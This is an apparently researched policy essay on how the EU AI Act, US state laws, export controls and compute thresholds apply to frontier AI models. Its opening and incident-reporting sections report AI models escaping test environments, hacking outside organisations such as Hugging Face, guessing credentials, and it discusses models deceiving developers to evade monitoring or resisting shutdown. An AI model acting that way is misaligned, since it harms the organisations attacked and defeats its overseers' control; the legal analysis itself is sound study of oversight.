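An OpenAI incident in May 2026 involved RubyGems, a public store of software packages. In July OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic announced that Claude models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

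The exemption seems to cover these incidents, since they happened during testing. It has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but that exception doesn't clearly apply here. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. Developers who meant to keep a model inside a closed environment weren't running such a trial, even though the model ended up in the real world.

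The Commission has given at least three accounts of why the Act might apply anyway. It told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use of a model, including tests like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess incidents case by case. It told Soares that providers of advanced models have duties "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. In October, an unnamed official said that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the official and reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a lab.

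These accounts lead to different results. If a model escapes during a test and damages only an American company, the official's account doesn't cover it, but the lifecycle account might. If a company quietly uses a powerful model for a year and nothing goes wrong, only the first two accounts could apply. To work out its obligations, a developer would need to know which account the Commission will rely on.

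Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, made a similar complaint. He told MLex that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty" and asked the Commission to clarify its reading of the exemption as soon as possible. He said the Act needs updating if the exemption covers models that break out and enter the market on their own.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, rejected that reading, arguing that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts acting in the real world. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into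 service.

Uuk argues from the Act's purpose and Scannell from its words. The purpose supports Uuk's reading, since the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. These incidents involved at least cyber offence. But Scannell's reading fits the wording better, at least for a model that its developer never meant to offer to anyone. Both "placing on the market" and "putting into service" involve a provider supplying something, and a developer whose model breaks out hasn't supplied it.

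The lifecycle argument is stronger when the model under test is closely related to a product. If an experimental version came from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale in Europe, the two would count as one model under the Commission's guidelines, and the Commission could argue that this model was on the market before the test began. This could matter in the Hugging Face case, where an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes. Whether the Act applies may therefore depend on how OpenAI built that model, even if the company never planned to sell it.

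Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that because the Act is product legislation, it is hard to interpret how it applies to unreleased models. He drew a comparison with EU product liability rules, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether an AI company should only have to say it didn't want an accident, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent one.

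### What the Commission has done

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It was hiring 38 more people (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*).

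On 26 August a spokesman said the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests covered safety, security and training. In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient and had sent both companies requests for information.

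*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. It also includes a Commission spokesperson's statement that the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then focus on what the companies did before the tests, without having to call the escape itself a release. It would still have to show that the duty to assess risks applied to those models at that stage.

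Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to submit a report the Act required on the RubyGems incident, which happened during a test. If the Act did require a report, the exemption can't have covered everything that happened during that test.

The available penalties are also designed for models that are sold as products. The AI Office can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, and it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall has little effect on a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has shut a model down and is using a different one. He suggested that regulators consider measures such as restricting a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problems.

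### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer can be required to report an incident even if it hasn't deployed anything. SB 53 and New York's law both require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and provide for reports to include whether the incident involved internal use. Whether the state learns promptly of a model's escape depends on how "critical safety incident" is defined. The two states define it the same way, and the FRONTIER Act copies their list of incidents but removes two conditions.

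| Type of incident | California and New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Yes |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Only outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same conditions |

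A frontier model might escape during a hacking test, enter another company's network and copy customer records without injuring anyone. This loss of control wouldn't count under the state definitions, which require death or bodily injury. It would count if the model instead shut down a hospital's computers and a patient was hurt as a result.

The clause on catastrophic risk probably doesn't help either. The conduct it covers includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, but a risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A regulator could argue that a small theft of data was a catastrophic risk materialising on a lesser scale, though this would be a strained reading.

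That leaves the clause on deception, which excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. A hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion arguably wouldn't apply if a model hid its activity from the people running the test. A developer could reply that the test was also meant to reveal concealment. The regulator would still need to show materially increased catastrophic risk, and the clause wouldn't cover a model that escaped without deceiving anyone.

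So the state definitions would probably not cover the escape in this example, and the developer would not have to report it promptly. The state might learn of it later from a quarterly summary, if testing counts as internal use.

The FRONTIER Act would probably treat it as a loss of control and require the developer to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to believe an incident had happened. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could say it never lost control because it could have switched the model off at any moment. Google's case raises a different doubt. The company said Gemini believed the credentials it guessed were within the scope of the test. A model that misunderstands its instructions may be out of control, or may be following careless instructions.

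Without an injury condition, the phrase could also cover trivial events. A coding agent that deletes the wrong folder has done something its developer didn't want, but a regulator that received a report of every such mistake would struggle to find the serious ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's Code of Practice. Kwon and Casper note that its reporting duty covers "serious cybersecurity breaches" at any point in a model's life, even if the developer never releases the model. This wording fits the 2026 escapes better than either American definition, because it depends on what happened to the victim's systems and doesn't require anyone to decide who was in control. "Serious" is still vague, and the duty applies only if the Act covers the model.

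## Does answering prompts over the internet count as exporting a model?

In June 2026 the US government read "export" broadly, and two of the most capable AI models went offline for everyone within hours. Most of the disputes over "deploy" and "placing on the market" began instead with a company reading a term narrowly.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a later version of Mythos Preview, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use in hacking. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national anywhere without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's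 letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### From the letter to the word "release"

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which control goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security normally publishes lists of what needs a licence and for which countries. The Bureau can act faster by privately notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that certain transactions now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation.

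Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) therefore says the method is not new but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, set out in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the regulations that lets the Bureau require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The first ground fits the order badly, because the order applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Russian officer. That section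 also lets the Bureau require a licence only for exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, so a letter can't use it to cover an activity that is none of these.

An export in the ordinary sense is sending or taking an item out of the United States. The item can be intangible, such as a file. A "deemed export" can happen without anything crossing a border. If someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreigner, the regulations treat this as an export to the foreigner's home country. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows controlled chip designs to a visiting French colleague has exported them to France under this rule. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreigners.

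When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable to summarise a contract, the legal question is whether Anthropic has sent a controlled item abroad. When a Canadian student in Boston makes the same request, the question is instead whether Anthropic has released technology or source code.

### What the user receives

Neither of them ever receives the model's weights or source code. They send a prompt to Anthropic's servers and get text back.

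The best argument that the lawyer's use isn't an export comes from the Bureau's own past opinions, which the law firm Wiley summarises in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau held that a company exported nothing when it hosted software on a US server and let foreigners use it remotely, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. In 2009 it had also concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was outside the regulations. The opinions are still on the Bureau's website, and Mayer Brown says companies across the industry have relied on them. An agency can reinterpret its rules, but the letter seems to be based simply on the assumption that they already covered remote access.

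The student's case depends on the meaning of "release". When the Bureau revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because such access doesn't reveal the technology. Even briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this to Fable and concludes that calling a chatbot's reply a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". That seems right for an ordinary user, who learns almost nothing about how the model works from a summary of a contract.

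The essay also draws an analogy with object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which is almost unreadable. The definition of a deemed export covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The student could therefore receive a complete program as object code without a deemed export, and an API user receives much less than a complete program.

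This analogy is persuasive, but it helps only with people inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. It also assumes that extracting a model's abilities from its answers is about as hard as reverse engineering a program, and distillation may be much easier. Commerce could argue that the reason for leaving out object code doesn't extend to AI models, but it would still need to show that the user had received technology or source code.

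In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would add the missing power by extending export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) says the House felt this was necessary because export controls hadn't traditionally covered foreign access to American online software. The House's vote is weaker evidence than the Bureau's opinions, because a bill that only one chamber has passed doesn't settle what existing law means, and legislators sometimes write a new law just to remove doubt.

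### The government's better arguments

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the weights, the model's answers, and any use of the model.

Export law applies most clearly to the weights. If the model counts as technology, a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives controlled technology. But a ban limited to the weights wouldn't affect customers, and it could keep some of Anthropic's researchers from fixing the flaw that worried the government.

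It is not certain that a model is "technology". The 2018 act defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick didn't identify any such item. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so it doesn't show that the drafters meant to cover this kind of model.

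In January 2025, under President Biden, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of certain model weights under a new classification, 4E091. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the formal removal to 19 November 2026, though lawyers often describe the rule as rescinded from May 2025. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations still contained an entry for weights that his department had said it wouldn't enforce. That entry would have done little to restrict API users anyway, because they don't receive weights.

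To reach those users, Commerce could argue that a model's answers gradually reveal the model itself. Someone who sends enough prompts can use the answers to train a rival, and Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Such copying is a serious policy concern, but the argument rests on a weak interpretation of "release". A customer who asks a few questions receives nothing like the model, and even someone who successfully trains a rival gets similar abilities, not Anthropic's weights or code. The argument could support a licence requirement for bulk querying, but Lutnick's order applied equally to someone who sent a single prompt.

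Rozenshtein argues more convincingly that some answers may themselves be controlled technology. For example, Fable might give a user abroad the information needed to develop controlled software for cyberattacks. An engineer who emailed the same text might need a licence, and it's hard to see why a model's reply should be exempt. The Bureau's old opinions wouldn't protect Anthropic in that case, since they covered only users who received no controlled technology.

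This argument justifies a much narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. He named the two models rather than a category of answer, and most answers have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers the model hasn't yet written are at most potentially accessible to a user. Rozenshtein accepts that Commerce would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers.

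The two sides disagreed about this. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, described this as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

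In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) points out that Anthropic's reply matters only if the government means to control abilities that adversaries can't already get elsewhere. If having a dangerous ability is enough to justify control, nearly every frontier model could need a licence. The regulations don't specify which approach applies.

### Had Anthropic already published Fable?

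The regulations also exclude software that has already been widely disseminated, and Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion, according to the Harvard essay. The exclusion is an awkward fit for Fable, because the public had used the service for three days but had never received the software.

Commerce would have trouble making that objection, though. If giving people access to Fable counts as releasing the model, Anthropic released it to the general public on 9 June, which is at least close to publishing it. If access doesn't count as release, the order covered little beyond the staff who handled the weights and perhaps some dangerous answers. Mythos 5 doesn't raise this problem because only selected partners ever had access to it.

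The Treasury's sanctions on Russia expressly cover certain cloud-based services, so the government can write a rule that includes remote use. But the Treasury issues sanctions under a different statute from export controls, with its own protection for "informational materials", so Commerce can't simply copy the Treasury's broader wording.

### How the dispute ended

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. DW reports that in return Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models.

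Lutnick didn't concede the legal point. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the letter as ending the requirement for exports "including deemed export or deemed reexport", and Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes legal technology and has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic had restored access, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial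 AI infrastructure without warning".

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

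It may be easier for a government to stretch a definition than for a company to narrow one. A company that reads "deploy" narrowly risks a fine if a regulator later disagrees. When Commerce read "export" broadly, Anthropic had to obey first and argue afterwards, and it faced criminal penalties if it guessed wrong. Eighteen days was also too short for a court to rule. HSF Kramer suggests that businesses in Anthropic's position may get faster and better results by cooperating than by litigating. That is probably sound advice for each company, but if they all follow it, no court will get to decide what "export" means.

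Commerce has since issued a rule on remote access, but it controls chips and servers, not models. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Since 19 November, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

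The drafters applied the licence requirement to the supply of the chip, which is plainly an export, and made the need for a licence depend partly on who the remote customer is. They therefore didn't need to call renting a distant chip an export. They went further with data centres that already have their chips. According to Morrison Foerster, a centre that starts serving such customers above the threshold may need a licence for an "in-country transfer", even if the chips never move.

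## What counts as training, and what does a limit on training forbid?

Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for capability partly because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. The European Commission adds that training compute reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data, so a regulator can set one threshold instead of two.

For many language models, the number of operations in training is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens takes roughly 8 × 10^25 operations. A developer can also estimate this number from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached.

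The EU uses two compute thresholds, 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model and 10^25 for presumed systemic risk. The lower one is based on a recital that associates generality with having at least a billion parameters. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of very roughly that size and got figures between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

The American threshold for training compute is 10^26 operations. It dates from President Biden's 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, it appears in the California, New York and Illinois statutes and in a draft federal bill. Maldonado thinks it has no strong technical basis.

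Suppose the trillion-parameter model is then trained with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. If this takes another 3 × 10^25 operations, neither stage passes 10^26, but together they come to 1.1 × 10^26. Under SB 53, both stages count toward the total, because its definition, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, includes computing for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Biden's order didn't mention later training, so the developer could have argued that its model was below the threshold.

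Even California's wording is somewhat ambiguous. Reinforcement learning uses computation both to generate attempts and to adjust the weights. If the attempts took 2 × 10^25 of the 3 × 10^25 operations, a developer that counted only the adjustments would arrive at a total of 9 × 10^25 and have no obligations under the law. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally covers both parts, but this isn't explicit in the definition.

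### Fine-tuning, expansion and longer answers

If a law ignores fine-tuning, a developer can stop the first training run just below the compute threshold and call the rest of the training fine-tuning. But counting all fine-tuning creates a lot of bookkeeping for little benefit, since it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) tried to determine which fine-tuning should count by finding the smallest amount of extra training that makes a detectable difference.

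They used test loss data from a 2022 paper on the language model Chinchilla. Test loss is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Its standard deviation was around 1%, so they took a 2% fall as enough to be 95% certain that a model had really improved. They assumed that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. A 2% fall then requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, an increase of 14.4% that they rounded up to 15%. They propose counting fine-tuning towards a threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one go or in several.

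In the example above, reinforcement learning used 37.5% as much compute as pre-training, so it would count. But a developer that pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with 1.3 × 10^25 would stay exempt despite a total of 1.03 × 10^26, because fine-tuning used just over 14% as much compute as pre-training. The proposal would have tightened Biden's order, which Pistillo and Villalobos had in mind, but it would loosen SB 53.

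The 14.4% figure is also less precise than it looks. With an exponent of −0.10 instead of −0.15, the same calculation gives 22%. The calculation also measures improvement in predicting text generally, whereas the laws are mostly about particular dangerous abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. So a 15% rule would catch a second pre-training run that a developer calls fine-tuning, but it could miss a small run aimed at one dangerous skill.

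Model expansion is another way to save compute. A developer adds new, untrained parameters to a trained model and trains the larger network, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. The studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected report compute savings of 20% to 76% compared with training a model of the same size from scratch. At those rates, an expanded model could match a model trained from scratch with 10^26 operations using between 2.4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest an American threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations for expanded models, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious, and European thresholds ten times lower.

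These numbers are a weak basis for a legal threshold. The savings vary with the method, and many were measured on small models such as BERT-Base and GPT2-Medium, so it's uncertain how well they carry over to the largest models. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments weren't designed to measure these savings. A simpler precaution is to add the compute used before and after the expansion, which the EU's cumulative total probably already does. This covers a developer that splits a large run in two, but not one that achieves the same abilities with less compute.

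A developer can also shift compute from training to answering, for example by having a model write a hundred solutions and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can substitute for about a 100-fold increase in training compute. In maths and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer can substitute for a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase. They base these estimates on earlier experiments in which models produced many answers to each problem.

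They would therefore add heavy answering to the training total. A model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 to answer. If its developer raised that to 10^14, a thousandfold increase, the law would treat the model as if training had taken 10^26. (Their own example raises it to 10^15 and calls this three orders of magnitude, when it is four.)

Counting the compute a model uses when answering would be hard to put into practice. If customers can choose how long a model works on a problem, the same weights might be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The developer also wouldn't know the total before release, and knowing it by then was the main attraction of counting compute. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that shifting compute from training to answering is a costly way to avoid a rule because it makes answers expensive, but developers have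 good commercial reasons to do it anyway. Maldonado notes that newer reasoning models use much of their compute when answering. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act seems to count any of it, so the thresholds are becoming less informative even where nobody is trying to get around them.

### What goes into the total

Developers do plenty of computing that leaves no direct trace in the finished model, and published accounting rules differ on how to treat it. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), the 2024 guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, count only end-to-end training, leave out recomputation and discarded branches, and let calculations depend on context. Casper and colleagues think this would let developers hide much of a project. They would start by counting all the resources the developer uses for it.

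Suppose a developer trains five candidate models with 3 × 10^25 operations each and releases the best one. The forum's total would be 3 × 10^25, and Casper and colleagues' would be 1.5 × 10^26.

The Commission's guidelines are unclear on this. They exclude compute that contributes only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research, and that exclusion could cover the four rejected models. But under the same guidelines, a developer that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10. By that reasoning, the rejected models would count too. SB 53's reference to a single "original training run" favours the lower figure.

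| What the developer did | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generated private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Count |
| Used free synthetic data that someone else published | Leave out | Leave out |
| Started from someone else's open model | Count the original training | Leave out |
| Trained the model to refuse criminal requests | Count | Leave out if this doesn't also make the model more capable |
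| Tested for dangerous abilities | Leave out | Leave out |
| Repeated calculations to save memory | Leave out | Count |

Whether a developer must count the compute already spent on an open model can decide whether its own model crosses a threshold. If a start-up downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and adds 2 × 10^24 of its own, the Commission's total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. Casper and colleagues would count only the 2 × 10^24. They argue that it's often impossible to find out how much compute went into an open model, and that anyone could have downloaded the same abilities. Their rule is a reasonable measure of what the start-up contributed, but the Commission's is a better guide to what the finished model can do, though that doesn't settle whether the start-up is responsible for it.

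An exemption for published material is also easy to exploit. A developer could publish its own half-finished model, download it again and restart the count from zero. Casper and colleagues would therefore still count anything the same developer had published recently, such as within the six months before the project began. The Commission has no such safeguard for synthetic data. It excludes the compute used to generate data that is "publicly accessible", because such data may be impossible to tell apart from everything else on the web. Read literally, this would let a developer use 5 × 10^24 operations to generate data, post the data online and subtract the whole amount from its total. The Commission would have a good argument that this compute still counts under its general rule, because it contributed to the model's capabilities.

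The opposite concern is that counting safety work as training would discourage developers from doing it. Casper and colleagues exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, but they would require a justification that auditors can check, because developers may use a safety label for work that also makes a model more capable. The Commission counts all training that directly changes the weights, whatever its purpose, which is stricter but much easier to apply.

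Both accept estimates. The Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported figure, provided the developer uses its best judgement and documents its assumptions. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Casper and colleagues want itemised reports and separate triggers for compute and cost, so that exceeding either is enough, whereas the final version of SB 1047 required exceeding both. Buying data written by people, for example, costs a lot of money but uses no compute.

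### How many models are over each line?

By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably been trained with more than 10^23 operations, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 had 33 entries in mid-2025, and another 22 models might have belonged on it. Only two models had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

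All these numbers are surely higher now. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. It counts models that share a pre-training run as one, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above a compute threshold. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its own tests. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is too low by the same factor, the model is above 10^26.

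The growing numbers have made the European threshold controversial. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to update it, that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Nine months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

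Maldonado objects that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover a couple of hundred, and wants Congress to have a federal centre develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would follow the risk more closely, but it would be less clear which models it covered.

In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept that developers need a clear line but worry that some will stop training just short of it, leaving their models more prone to errors and bias. Developers seem unlikely to do this under SB 53, because the main benefit would be not having to publish documents and report incidents, which is too small to justify a worse product. The incentive to stop early would be much stronger if the law prohibited training above the line.

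### Caps on the size of a training run

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. The agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

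The cap is a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53, and some existing models are already above it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a cap that is too high far worse than one that is too low. People could keep using existing models.

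To enforce this, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips and prohibit clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. On the Commission's assumptions about the H100's speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations, but only about 15 days to reach 10^22. The chip limit would therefore do a lot to enforce the ban, but much less to make people seek approval for medium-sized runs.

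Existing models are the hardest case for a cap, because someone could take a model already trained with more than 10^24 operations and improve it with fairly little further training. The draft therefore bans post-training above 10^23 operations. But reinforcement learning involves generating huge numbers of answers, and a data centre doing that may look much like one serving customers. This could be a serious weakness, because the monitors' first task is to distinguish training from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and later rely on tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips.

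The usual objection to compute thresholds is that better methods produce the same abilities with less compute. This matters more for a ban than for a reporting rule, because an outdated cap might let somebody legally build what it was supposed to prevent, while an outdated reporting threshold means the state misses some documents.

Scher and colleagues accept this objection. They would let the coalition change the thresholds, and would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. That is probably necessary, but it means the treaty can't rely on numerical thresholds alone. Officials would have to decide, for example, whether a paper on training medical models more efficiently counts as prohibited research.

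They also concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the United States' technological lead, and that inspections could leak sensitive information, but they think racing towards superintelligence would be worse.

### Bans on capabilities and on self-improvement

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban certain AI systems based on what they can do, regardless of how much compute went into them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines artificial superintelligence as either a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or a system that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Individuals who violate or circumvent the ban could go to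 prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the corporate death penalty.

It is unclear which humans a system has to match. Models on sale today outperform an average adult at many kinds of writing, translation and programming, which is arguably already a broad range of tasks. Reason magazine objects in the title of *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the ban would cover existing systems. If the standard is the best specialist in each field, far fewer models would qualify, perhaps none. The phrase "easily be modified" widens the definition further, since it could cover a model that falls short until someone fine-tunes it or connects it to better tools.

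The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that gives "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of a banned ability. But under the sponsors' summary, a new federal agency would "supervise the removal" of the same ability. Developers need to know whether a model becomes illegal when a test finds this ability or only has to be repaired.

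Sanders's announcement cited the Hugging Face attack, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That case shows how hard it could be to decide which models the ban covers. The summary lists unauthorised cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities. If a model only has to be able to carry out such an attack, the ban would also cover models that companies use to find flaws in their own software, because both tasks require the same technical skill. If the model must also be inclined to attack without permission, the developer has to show how it would behave in situations nobody has tested.

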